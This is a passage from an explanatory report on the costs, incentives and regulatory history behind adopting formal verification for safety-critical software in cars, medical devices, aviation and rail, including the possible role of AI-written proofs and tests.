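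Annotation is a more mixed case. Provers often need annotations that state intermediate facts, such as loop invariants, which stay true each time a loop repeats. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to add them, and Dantas and colleagues report similar work with the model checker ESBMC. If a proposed invariant is wrong, the proof fails. However, the Scania modules that Patil and colleagues studied contain no loops. They need functional contracts instead, and a mistake in a contract can pass unnoticed.

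Maintenance should become cheaper, because a model can repair a proof or write a new one when the code changes. None of these experiments followed a product through several releases, so they don't show how often the repair would succeed without an engineer's help.

Poor requirements remain a serious barrier. A model can translate an English sentence into a formula in seconds, and a failed proof can reveal that two requirements conflict. But only someone who knows the truck can decide what should happen between 1 and 2 km/h. As proofs get cheaper, deciding on requirements will take up a larger share of the total cost.

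AI need not make tool qualification much harder. Under ISO 26262, a code-writing model would have a tool impact of TI2 because it could introduce an error. If a qualified prover checks all the properties that matter, the company could argue for TD1, the highest rating for error detection, and the model would then need no qualification, though the prover still would. Rocq's small kernel is easier to justify than a chain of solvers whose answers the company has to trust, but an assessor would also have to accept the formal description of the processor, whose accuracy the kernel cannot check.

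The experiments include no reported case of an assessor or regulator accepting an AI-written proof in place of a test. A company that proposed this would have to defend two unfamiliar practices at once, replacing a test with a proof and using AI to write the proof.

### AI-written code and AI-written tests

AI could also increase the demand for proof. Gavran (2026) argues in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that engineers understand AI-written programs less well than their own, so they need other grounds for trusting them. If writing code takes almost no time, companies have more to gain from making verification faster. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Amilon and colleagues, writing about trucks, argue that experienced engineers may follow the rules for module interactions without explicit checks, but that code from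 a language model needs such checks.

This reasoning supports more verification, but that could mean more testing. ISO 26262's ratings for unit verification don't depend on who wrote the code, and assessors already know how to judge a test report. A language model can write unit tests until they reach the required coverage. It may misread a requirement and expect the wrong result, but a reviewer can probably spot that more easily in a test with specific numbers than in a logical formula.

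AI can also look for faults directly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults that break a program's unwritten rules and rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect. The company tried four ways of using language models, and the simplest worked best. Such a search can't show that no faults remain, but it doesn't require contracts.

The break-even example for 20 modules shows how much reducing the work on tests could matter. The numbers here are invented. Suppose AI cuts the work on each module from ten days to two, which engineers spend checking contracts. Updating the proof takes a tenth of a day after a code change, and two days instead of five after a requirement change. As before, a fifth of changes alter a requirement. In the last row, AI also cuts the work on tests and reviews to a quarter of its previous level.

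| Use of AI | Upfront cost | Average gain per change | Changes to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 days | 0.8 days | 500 |
| Proofs only | 240 days | 1.7 days | 140 |
| Proofs and tests | 240 days | 0.07 days | 3,400 |

Under these assumptions, reducing the work of testing more than cancels the benefit of reducing the work of proof, because a company then saves less time by dropping a test. The argument for proof then depends on the faults that tests would miss, such as a memory error that only an attacker would trigger. If an assessor insists on keeping all the tests, AI still reduces the work of maintaining the proofs alongside them from an average of 1.4 days per change to about half a day.

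## What engineers report and whom companies hire

Language models can write proofs, but a company still needs people who can decide what to prove and judge whether a contract matches the requirement. Three studies of people who know formal methods found that a lack of skills is a major obstacle to wider use. But most of the evidence comes from researchers and enthusiasts, and none of the studies gives separate results for car or medical-device makers.

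### Interviews with people who write proofs

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, researchers at ETH Zurich interviewed 30 people who had worked on deductive verification. They asked each person to describe a success and a failure, then discussed which parts of the work were hardest and what kept the method from being used more widely. They excluded one interview from the analysis because the person turned out to have no experience with the method.

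Of the remaining 29 interviewees, 22 said a key reason to verify software is that it is critical. Nineteen said verification takes a lot of expertise, which hinders adoption. Twelve mentioned the problem of maintaining proofs as code changes. Ten mentioned cost relative to benefit, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". These numbers count only the people who brought up each subject, so the 19 who did not mention cost may still think it matters.

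Part of verification expertise is the habit of thinking about all inputs at once rather than one at a time. Nine interviewees said verification requires a different mindset from ordinary programming.

Engineers also need to know how the tools behave. Automated provers can slow down or stop without an answer when given too many facts, so users learn to hide the irrelevant ones. Eight interviewees complained of unstable proofs, where a small change to a definition makes seemingly unrelated proofs fail. An engineer who doesn't know the prover well may be unable to tell whether the code is wrong, the contract is too weak or the tool has run out of time.

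Unstable proofs help explain a tension in the interviewees' advice. They recommended starting verification early, because engineers can then design the code to be easy to prove, but they also found proof most practical for code that has stopped changing. Scania would find it hard to wait for that, because it updates some of its truck software every week.

The ETH researchers found their interviewees mainly through professional contacts. Of the 30, 21 worked in universities or the public sector, 14 were students, mostly doctoral, and only three described themselves as software developers or proof engineers. Seventeen help develop tools they use. Such people have reasons to favor proof, so their complaints are more convincing than their praise. They also knew more about industry than one would expect from their job titles, since 27 of the interviews covered projects at a company or with an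 industrial partner. But the researchers invited only people with experience of verification, so they did not hear from managers who had considered proof and rejected it.

### Two larger surveys

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, asked prominent experts in the field 30 questions. Of the 170 people invited, 130 replied, including three winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

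One question listed 18 possible reasons why industry does not use formal methods more widely, and each expert could choose up to 12. The most common choice, at 72%, was that engineers lack proper training. Next, at 67% each, were limited and poorly maintained academic tools and poor integration into industrial development. Only 27% chose high cost without immediate benefit, and 13% thought that other approaches to software quality work better. Because the experts could choose so many reasons, the percentages show which obstacles they considered real, but not which one they thought decisive.

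These experts had spent much of their careers on formal methods, and 90% expected industry to use them more widely in future. But about two-thirds said the methods were so far ready for extensive industrial use only to a limited extent.

For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed a more varied group with an online questionnaire, which they advertised in places such as LinkedIn groups on ISO 26262. The later version of their paper covers 216 responses, collected between August 2017 and March 2019. Half the respondents had used formal methods in industry, as engineers, managers or consultants. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that only 1 to 2% of the people they could have reached responded, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

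Respondents rated scalability, the ability to handle large and varied systems, as the hardest of seven obstacles, followed by skills and education. People who had used formal methods in practice worried more about scalability, while those who had not, many of them students, worried more about skills. Engineers may therefore see learning the method as the main problem until they have learned it and try to apply it to a whole product. Another possible explanation is that people who found the method too hard gave up before using it in practice.

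Gleirscher and Marmsoler compared their results with a British survey published in 1993 and reached nearly the same conclusions. Tools had improved, but engineers still struggled with the notation and the mathematics, and organisations still resisted changes to their processes. If these obstacles persisted through 25 years of improving tools, further improvements of the same kind probably won't remove them.

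### Where the studies agree and disagree

| | *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* | Garavel and colleagues | Gleirscher and Marmsoler |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29 users of deductive verification | 130 experts | 216 professionals, researchers and students |
| Methods covered | Deductive verification | All formal methods | All formal methods |
| Skills | 19 raised expertise | 72% chose lack of training | Second-hardest of seven obstacles |
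| Cost | 10 raised it | 27% chose it | Not listed, but some respondents added a lack of resources |
| Maintaining proofs | 12 raised it | Not listed | Least difficult of seven obstacles |

The agreement on skills is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers asked in different ways, several years apart. The low figures for cost may understate its importance, because training, slow proofs and specialist staff all cost money. A manager might see one large expense where an expert sees several separate problems. The 22 interviewees who pointed to critical software were also judging cost, since they thought the effort was worthwhile mainly where a failure would be serious.

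The studies' findings differ most clearly on maintenance, perhaps largely because the studies covered different methods. Engineers can often rerun a model checker after a change with little extra work, whereas a deductive proof may need new annotations. In the survey by Gleirscher and Marmsoler, users of theorem provers rated maintenance as a tough problem more often than users of model checkers did. Upkeep may therefore be modest for a car maker that only wants to model-check its designs. The interviews are more relevant to one that wants to prove code against contracts.

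Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that private interest was the strongest reason for using formal methods and that regulators were only a minor one. This finding describes how engineers behave when the rules leave them a choice, since, as they note, standards did not require formal methods even for the most critical systems. They think that regulators could become a much stronger motive if recommendations turned into requirements.

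The experts surveyed by Garavel and colleagues had more confidence in regulation. Nearly all thought that formal methods could definitely or probably make certification easier, and 47% said that poor integration into standard certification processes was holding the methods back. When asked who could best spread formal methods in industry, they were given a list of universities, research institutes and companies, but some wrote in governments and certification authorities. Many also called for stricter rules on software quality that examine the product rather than the development process. Their support for such rules is unsurprising, since the rules would make their own skills more valuable. It is better evidence that formal methods could meet strict requirements than that regulators are likely to impose them.

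### How much the surveys reveal about cars and medical devices

Gleirscher and Marmsoler asked respondents where they had used formal methods and where they intended to. Intentions exceeded past use in every industry they listed. However, their transport category combined cars with aircraft, ships, trains and cable cars, and their device category included computer chips and consumer electronics as well as medical equipment. Aviation and rail already accept proofs, and chip designers routinely use formal verification, so engineers in those industries could account for much of the interest in both categories.

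Garavel and colleagues kept the answers anonymous and collected no information about the respondents' work, so nobody can separate the results by industry. The experts' written comments contain only hints about particular industries. One expert thought the field had probably missed an opportunity to introduce formal methods into medical-device design, but Philips Healthcare was among the companies that experts said had adopted them.

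In the ETH interviews, the most common projects involved algorithms, cryptography, security and systems code, where engineers often have a published algorithm or protocol to verify against. Eleven of the 29 interviewees said that proof is practical only when requirements are well defined. Scania's truck software often lacked well-defined requirements. The interviews may therefore make proof look easier than it would be at a typical car maker.

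### Scania's difficulty in hiring specialists

Nyberg and colleagues give the only detailed account of these problems from inside a vehicle maker, Scania. In 2018 the company had about 4,000 engineers in research and development, of whom about 1,000 worked on trucks' electrical systems, mostly writing software. The most common degree was in mechanical engineering, followed by electrical engineering and applied physics. Few engineers had a computer science background, and most had learned programming from colleagues rather than at university.

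These engineers have more to learn before they can use deductive verification than the average programmer at a software company does. An engineer who understands exactly how a gearbox should behave may never have studied logic. A newly hired verification specialist would know logic but would depend on colleagues to explain the gearbox. Writing a correct contract requires both kinds of knowledge, so the company could not hand the work to one recruit.

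Scania's managers generally favoured formal verification, but they often underestimated the effort and skill it required. Hiring a specialist would also have added to the expenses of a department that watched its costs closely, and the company's trials had not produced the evidence senior managers wanted before approving the hire.

Nyberg and colleagues also report that managers would have found it easier to justify hiring a specialist if they had known that competitors were using formal verification or planning to, but it was not yet a trend in the car industry. If every company waits for another to go first, none of them hires, even if several would benefit. Companies that keep their use of formal verification secret make this worse, because managers elsewhere can't follow their example.

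Nyberg and colleagues recommended sharing successful pilot projects between companies and developing methods that engineers could use without deep expertise. A company that works with a university, as Scania does with KTH, can consult specialists without hiring them permanently, but much of the knowledge stays outside the company.

### Where specialists could come from

Half the experts surveyed by Garavel and colleagues thought universities paid too little attention to formal methods, and another 32% thought the teaching was sufficient but scattered. Garavel and colleagues wrote that courses were shrinking at many universities, probably because people considered them too difficult, and that companies were moving many engineers with this expertise to other priorities, especially AI.

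Better computer science courses would do little for a company that mostly recruits mechanical engineers. Training for people already in work would help more, and 70% of the experts supported it. The ETH researchers also recommend practical training with the tools, and suggest that companies new to verification work with the tools' developers, whose help several interviewees had found very useful.

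A car maker that prefers to recruit specialists competes with other industries. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek et al.) has authors from Amazon Web Services, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the safety-systems company CLEARSY. One expert in the 2020 survey thought that Google, Facebook and Amazon had stronger research groups in formal methods than most universities. A specialist can join an established team at one of these companies, whereas the first one at a car maker might have to spend months explaining formal methods.

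How many specialists a company needs depends on what it wants to prove. Experts in the 2020 survey split almost evenly on whether the future users of formal methods would be many ordinary software engineers (42%) or a few skilled experts (44%). Many of their comments combined the two answers, with ordinary engineers using automated checks built into their normal tools and specialists doing the modelling, specification and difficult proofs. On this view, a company could rule out run-time errors with few or no new recruits, but it would need far more people who can write contracts to make proof the normal method for its most critical software.

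### How to read job advertisements

Job advertisements could show whether companies are building such teams. One expert in the 2020 survey suggested judging the influence of formal methods by job offers, spending on tool licences and contracts with research institutions, and saw no big impact by any of these measures. Another wrote that more companies were hiring formal methods engineers. Neither expert gave figures, and none of the three studies counted vacancies, so they don't show how many formal methods jobs car and device makers advertise.

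A useful count of job postings would start with the careers pages of car makers, their suppliers, self-driving companies and medical-device makers, because job boards often list the same opening several times. It would record the date and the search terms, which should include "formal verification", "formal methods", "model checking" and "abstract interpretation". The search should also include the names of tools such as Frama-C, Astrée and Polyspace, because an employer that uses a verifier may call the work "static analysis" and never mention formal methods.

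Searches also return many irrelevant job posts. A search for "SPARK" finds jobs involving Apache Spark, a data-processing system. "Verification engineer" usually means someone who tests products. Even "formal verification" often refers to chip design, where engineers routinely use it to check that two versions of a circuit behave identically. This is a particular problem at companies like NVIDIA, which makes both chips and car software.

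Someone therefore has to read each advertisement and sort it by what the job involves. The wording in these examples is invented.

| Advertisement | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "You will prove braking software against contracts. Experience with SPARK or Frama-C required." | The company wants people to write proofs |
| "You will develop ASIL D software. Knowledge of formal methods is a plus." | Interest in proof, but the job does not depend on it |
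| "You will plan and run unit tests under IEC 62304." | Ordinary testing |
| "You will apply formal verification to processor designs." | Chip verification, not software |
| "Master's thesis: model checking of gearbox software." | A trial, possibly with no plan to continue |

Only the first is good evidence that a company is building its own ability to prove software correct. The second is ambiguous, because employers often list more skills than they expect to find.

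### What advertisements miss

A search on a single day can easily overlook small teams. Suppose that 20 companies each employ five proof specialists, who stay for five years on average. Each company then has to fill about one post a year. If an advertisement stays online for six weeks, the number visible on any given day is, on average:

> 20 companies × 1 vacancy a year × 6/52 of a year ≈ 2.3 advertisements

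The search would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding no advertisements, even though the companies employed 100 specialists between them. If each company had 50 specialists instead of five, the same search would find about 23 advertisements. These numbers are invented, but they show that a one-day count could reveal whether proof had become a normal method across the industry, though it could hardly distinguish a few small teams from none. Repeating the search every month for a year would give a much better estimate.

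Some formal verification work never leads to a job opening at a car or device maker. Consultants and tool vendors do some of it with their own specialists. Companies can also retrain their staff, as Philips did for its X-ray software. A job advertisement for the Philips team might have asked only for software developers.

AI could further weaken the connection between hiring and adoption. Eight of the ETH interviewees looked forward to using AI to generate specifications and proofs. If that works well, a company could adopt formal verification while advertising for requirements engineers rather than people who can guide a prover.

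None of the three studies examined whether assessors have enough staff who can judge a proof. If assessors such as the TÜV companies began recruiting people who can review contracts and provers' assumptions, that would suggest they expected manufacturers to submit them.

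## What companies did when oversight tightened

Regulators have already tightened the rules for safety-critical software several times, so the evidence isn't limited to surveys of what engineers expect from stricter rules. Regulators can name proof as a method, let it replace other evidence, or make failure more expensive and leave the method to the company. Aviation has the clearest example of a rule that lets proof replace tests, and aircraft makers have published more about the results than anyone else.

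### Aviation before and after DO-333

An airliner cannot enter service until an authority has approved its software under a guideline called DO-178. The 1992 version, DO-178B, relied on testing. It had a good safety record, and *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports no deaths from software that implemented its requirements wrongly. But projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

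Airbus started looking for cheaper verification methods long before the rules changed. According to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, the company had been introducing formal verification since 2001. This included unit proof, in which engineers write a contract for each C function during detailed design and later use a tool to prove the code against it. Airbus replaced some unit tests this way in critical software for the A380, A350 and A400M. DO-178B did not fully recognise the method, so Airbus had to negotiate its acceptance with the authorities. The company reached the third degree of adoption, proof with certification credit, before any general rule provided for it.

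DO-178C, issued in late 2011, made the permission general through a supplement on formal methods called DO-333. Structural coverage makes no sense for code that nobody tests, so the supplement has companies show four other things:

- Each requirement has a proof, and engineers have justified every assumption behind it.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition.
- The code contains no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs.
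- No code is left over that serves no requirement. Engineers have to check this partly by review.

Scania's steering requirements would have failed the check on outputs because they did not specify what should happen between 1 and 2 km/h. ISO 26262 has no list of such checks.

A company must also show that what it proved about the source code still holds for the compiled program. Airbus later simplified this step by using a formally verified compiler. Bernardi and colleagues report that the compiler also improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%, a benefit unrelated to certification.

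Dassault Aviation has published the clearest figure for savings. Its engineers had to show that abnormal inputs could not break several hundred conditions in the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. Doing this by hand took about a person-month per release. In the company's trials, abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the conditions and deductive verification the rest. Setting up the proof also took about a person-month, but the team could then rerun it with little effort. After *n* releases, the saving is roughly:

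> *n* − 1 person-months

Dassault saves no labor on a single release and about nine person-months over ten releases, unless a major change to the algorithms requires the specialists again. However, the proof replaced manual analysis of conditions Dassault had never tested, so this figure doesn't show what a company saves by dropping unit tests.

DO-333 did not make proof common across the avionics industry. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (Dordowsky, 2015) describes a trial at ESG, a medium-sized company in Munich, that partially verified a small piece of a real avionics project. Dordowsky questioned whether a firm of that size could fit deductive verification into its normal work. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) reports that few businesses were considering the DO-333 route because of its perceived cost. Its method uses proof tools to generate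 tests instead, because engineers without training in formal methods can review tests.

By 2018, verification accounted for about 70% of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software, according to *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues. Airbus set out to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Under its new process, engineers write one formal contract per function, and a tool turns it into either a proof task or a set of checks for a unit test. They can prove the easy functions and test those that are hard to prove, without rewriting any specifications.

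Brahmi and colleagues estimate that unit proof suits about 90% of the code, and that about 90% of the proofs run automatically once engineers supply the loop invariants. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* gives a similar figure, 95%, for an avionics process that uses Frama-C. Airbus was then using the new process on two medium-sized projects. It expected to halve the costs on both, but had no firm measurements and had not reached its 75% target.

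### Rail

The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, grades software from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most critical level. It has been available since 2023 and replaced EN 50128, which lapsed on October 30, 2026, according to the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024).

CENELEC's standard *Railway Applications* (2023) recommends formal proof of software components at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4, which is stronger than the plain recommendation in ISO 26262. But the CENELEC standard also lists approved combinations of methods, which matter more in practice than these individual recommendations.

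| Level | Approved combinations for a software component |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 and 2 | Static analysis and test coverage, or testing and test coverage |
| SIL 3 and 4 | Formal proof, testing and test coverage, or static analysis, testing and test coverage |

At SIL 3 and 4, a proof can replace static analysis, which here includes data-flow analysis and design reviews, but not testing, which is mandatory. A rail supplier that uses proof still has an advantage over a car maker, because if it follows an approved combination of methods, the assessor must accept that choice and may question only whether the supplier applied the methods correctly.

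Rail companies run software developed with formal proof. *Formal Methods in Railways* (Ferrari and ter Beek, 2021) cites Line 14 of the Paris Metro and the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport. Engineers developed critical software for both with the B method, in which they start from an abstract specification, add detail in steps and prove that each step preserves what came before. Line 14 opened in 1998, three years before the first edition of EN 50128, so the published standard cannot have prompted the decision to use the B method there.

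Signalling also suits proof unusually well. An interlocking, the system that controls points and signals at a station, has a limited number of states, and its main safety requirement, that two trains must never receive conflicting routes, is easy to state. For the European Train Control System, suppliers start from very detailed specifications because equipment from different companies has to work together. Scania's engineers seldom had requirements of that quality.

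The research literature doesn't show how routinely rail suppliers use proof. Ferrari and ter Beek reviewed 328 studies published between 1989 and 2020. Industry took part in 79 of them, and only about five were full case studies. Most of the work concerned architecture and design rather than code.

### Infusion pumps after 2010

The FDA's campaign on infusion pumps made failures more expensive for manufacturers but did not favor formal proof. In April 2010 the FDA reported that manufacturers had recalled pumps 87 times in five years. It traced many of the problems to design and engineering, and concluded that handling them case by case had not worked. It announced additional requirements for manufacturers, and in the same month ordered Baxter to recall its Colleague pumps, about 200,000 of which were in American hospitals.

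The new requirements took more than four years to finalize. FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) replaced guidance from 1993 and recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case. *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015) notes that the safety case's argument should match the pump's risk and complexity. For example, a manufacturer could support the claim that a single accidental key press cannot change the dose with a test report, a study of nurses using the pump or a formal proof, and the guidance gives it no reason to prefer the proof.

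Manufacturers had to write these arguments, so the most certain result was more documentation. The FDA also observed that device makers were increasingly adopting static analysis, but it attributed this to the appearance of commercial tools and ordinary desktop computers fast enough to run them, rather than to its own campaign. No pump maker is publicly known to have responded by replacing tests with proofs.

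### The Toyota litigation

In 2010, after complaints that Toyota cars had accelerated by themselves, Congress requested an investigation and NHTSA brought in NASA. According to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*, 30 engineers spent ten months on the study and examined more than 280,000 lines of code with three static analysers. NASA also model-checked the software's logic. The investigators found no electronic cause.

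Koopman (2014), who testified as a software expert in a later lawsuit, argues that NASA's investigation did not clear the system. NASA had a tight schedule and did not analyse the software in a second chip that monitored the main processor. It also assumed that the memory had error correction, apparently because Toyota had said so. Model checking could not find faults in software the investigators did not have, or correct for facts they were missing.

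Toyota paid $48.8 million in civil penalties and recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States, according to NHTSA. That is about $6 per vehicle. The penalties concerned how quickly Toyota had carried out recalls, so they gave car makers a reason to report defects sooner, whatever method they used to verify software.

*On the Toyota UA Case and Liability* (Bagnara, 2021) recounts the 2013 trial in which an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a crash after software experts criticised its throttle control system. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The case showed car makers that hostile experts might read their source code in detail. A company preparing for that would want to show that it had followed coding rules and accepted practice. It can do so more cheaply with static analysis and ISO 26262 documents than with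 formal proof.

Toyota's most visible technical change was a brake override, which cuts engine power if the driver presses both pedals. It protects against a trapped pedal as well as a software fault, and it doesn't require proving the throttle code correct. Neither Toyota nor any competitor has publicly said that the litigation led it to adopt formal verification.

### UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates

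UN Regulations 155 and 156 have more force than a lawsuit because a car maker that doesn't comply can't sell its vehicles. They have applied in the European Union to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a vehicle maker to have a certificate for its security management system. For each vehicle type, the maker must then identify the threats, choose countermeasures and test them enough to show that they work. Regulation 156 sets similar conditions for software updates, including records of which approved software each vehicle has. Neither regulation mentions formal verification.

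Car makers responded with management systems, risk assessments, audits and security tests. Some also withdrew older models that would have been expensive to adapt. Porsche, for example, stopped selling the petrol Macan in the European Union in 2024.

Regulation 156 could still indirectly encourage formal verification. Before each update, the maker has to determine whether the change affects any function the authority has approved. If the code has contracts, a prover can recheck them in minutes. But the maker could instead rerun its automated tests, which it probably already has.

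### Pressures in December 2026

The European Union's new product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. As under the old law, an injured person need not show that the manufacturer was negligent. The new directive also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes a likely defect excessively difficult to prove.

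In countries that allow the defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. If the defect was an arithmetic overflow, the claimant could answer that provers on sale at the time would have found it. This standard is stricter than following generally accepted good practice. But the claimant could also argue that a better software test would have found the defect, and courts have not applied the new directive to any such case.

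Other changes in oversight have been mixed. The vote for the UN regulation on automated driving and NHTSA's withdrawal of AV STEP both came in June 2026. In 2025, the European Commission had withdrawn a proposal on AI liability.

Arguments for formal proof often include recall figures. AdaCore's *Investing in SPARK* cites a press report that software fixes account for more than a fifth of American car recalls, with almost 22% in 2022. These figures count recalls repaired with software, whereas the FDA's older figures for medical devices counted recalls caused by software. Proof would not necessarily have prevented a recall that was repaired with software. In early 2024, Tesla recalled about 2.2 million cars because the lettering on some warning lights was too small, and fixed it with a software update. If the specification contained the wrong letter size, a proof would have confirmed that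 the code displayed that size.

Over-the-air updates also make recalls cheaper. A maker that can repair two million cars overnight has less to gain from preventing a fault than one that must bring every car to a workshop, although neither kind of repair can undo crashes the fault has already caused.

### Proofs about vehicle protocols

Security concerns may lead carmakers to adopt formal verification more narrowly, for the protocols that a vehicle's computers use to communicate with one another, a workshop or the maker's servers. Krauß, Lauser and Zelle (2026), in *Wie ein mathematischer Beweis Schwachstellen identifiziert, die kein Test findet*, note that formal security analysis has long been standard in cryptography. They argue that the car industry should use it too, because insecure diagnostics, charging and updates can endanger safety functions.

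*Analysis of the DoIP Protocol for Security Vulnerabilities* (2022) examines a vehicle diagnostics protocol and explains how such an analysis works. Engineers give a prover such as Tamarin a model of the protocol, a description of the attacker's abilities and the security properties that should hold. The prover then searches for a proof of those properties or an attack that violates them.

Suppose a workshop computer sends a car the command "unlock", along with a code calculated from the command and a secret key. The car repeats the calculation and unlocks if the codes match. A tester confirms that the car accepts a correct code and rejects a wrong one. An engineer using a prover might instead state this property:

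> Each time the car unlocks, the workshop has sent a separate unlock command.

The model assumes that an attacker can record, block, alter and resend messages but doesn't know the key. The prover finds a violation in a few steps. The workshop sends the command once, the car unlocks, and the attacker later resends the recorded message to unlock it again. To prevent this, the car can send a new random number each time, and the workshop must include it in its calculation. The old code then no longer matches, and the prover can try to show that the property holds for any number of exchanges.

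Verifying protocols avoids several of the difficulties Scania met. Protocol specifications are short and fairly precise, they change slowly, and one analysis can serve every company that follows the same standard. Nobody has to persuade an assessor to give up a test. Such verification is the second degree of adoption, because it checks the design and not the code. A programmer can still implement a proven protocol badly, and the proof doesn't protect against a stolen key.

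Researchers have analysed a protocol for authenticating messages inside the car, and *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) extends formal verification to software updates. The standards themselves still need this kind of analysis. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in new standards for communication between a vehicle's computers. Attackers could use these flaws to take control of driver-assistance functions. The new rules for sending messages and handling errors also kept every known weakness of the older versions. Every maker that follows such a standard inherits its flaws, so a standards committee could prevent more harm by analysing a draft than any one company could by analysing its own cars.

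Proving an in-car protocol secure has limited benefit because attackers increasingly have other ways in, such as a badly protected phone app. Researchers in Sweden studied 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software reported between 2022 and 2024 and found that weaknesses had shifted from the car's own systems to the apps and cloud services connected to it, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* (2026).

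### Oversight compared with other causes

The table compares how the rules treated proof in each episode with what companies are known to have done.

| Episode | Treatment of proof | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, DO-333 | May replace tests | Unit proof at Airbus, little use at smaller firms |
| Rail, EN 50128 and EN 50716 | Highly recommended at the top levels, but tests remain | Proof and model checking in signalling |
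| FDA action on pumps | Manufacturer chooses the evidence | Safety cases, more static analysis |
| Toyota litigation | None | Recalls, settlements, a brake override |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | None | Management systems, audits, security tests, withdrawn models |

Companies replaced tests with proofs only where an authority agreed to it. Where they faced only penalties, they responded in other ways. This fits the idea that certification credit matters more than the consequences of failure. But in aviation the practice came before the rule. Airbus had used unit proof for years before DO-333, and companies with experience of proof helped write the rule. Moy and Ledinot's paper lists an Airbus specialist who belonged to the group that revised DO-178, and Ledinot represented Dassault in that group's formal methods group. Nyberg and colleagues hoped for the same sequence with cars.

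Cost explains Airbus's use of formal proof better than fear of failure does, since its tested software already had an excellent record. But part of that cost came from oversight, because the authorities required so much testing. Strict testing rules make proof attractive if regulators let it replace some of the tests; otherwise, they only leave companies less money for proof.

Better tools clearly helped, and Dassault could hardly have made its saving without them. But car makers can buy most of the same tools, so tools alone don't explain why aviation went further. The high cost of failure doesn't explain it either. The FDA suggested that this cost led both aerospace and car companies to adopt such methods early, and the Toyota recalls showed how expensive a car maker's failures can be.

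Stable code is a stronger candidate for formal verification than code that changes often. Dassault reruns nearly the same proof on each release, and a railway interlocking follows the same basic rules for decades. Scania, by contrast, changes some of its software every week, and its requirements are often unclear.

Company habits also matter, because ESG and Airbus had very different results under the same rule. Airbus had spent years moving formal verification methods from research projects to its ordinary development teams, which a medium-sized supplier could not easily copy.

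The causes can also be hard to separate within a single company. AdaCore cites both a safety standard and cost, writing that NVIDIA chose SPARK to reach the highest level of ISO 26262 as quickly and efficiently as possible. In the same paper, James Xu, who manages graphics-processor software security at NVIDIA, says the main reason was SPARK's guarantees, especially the absence of run-time errors.
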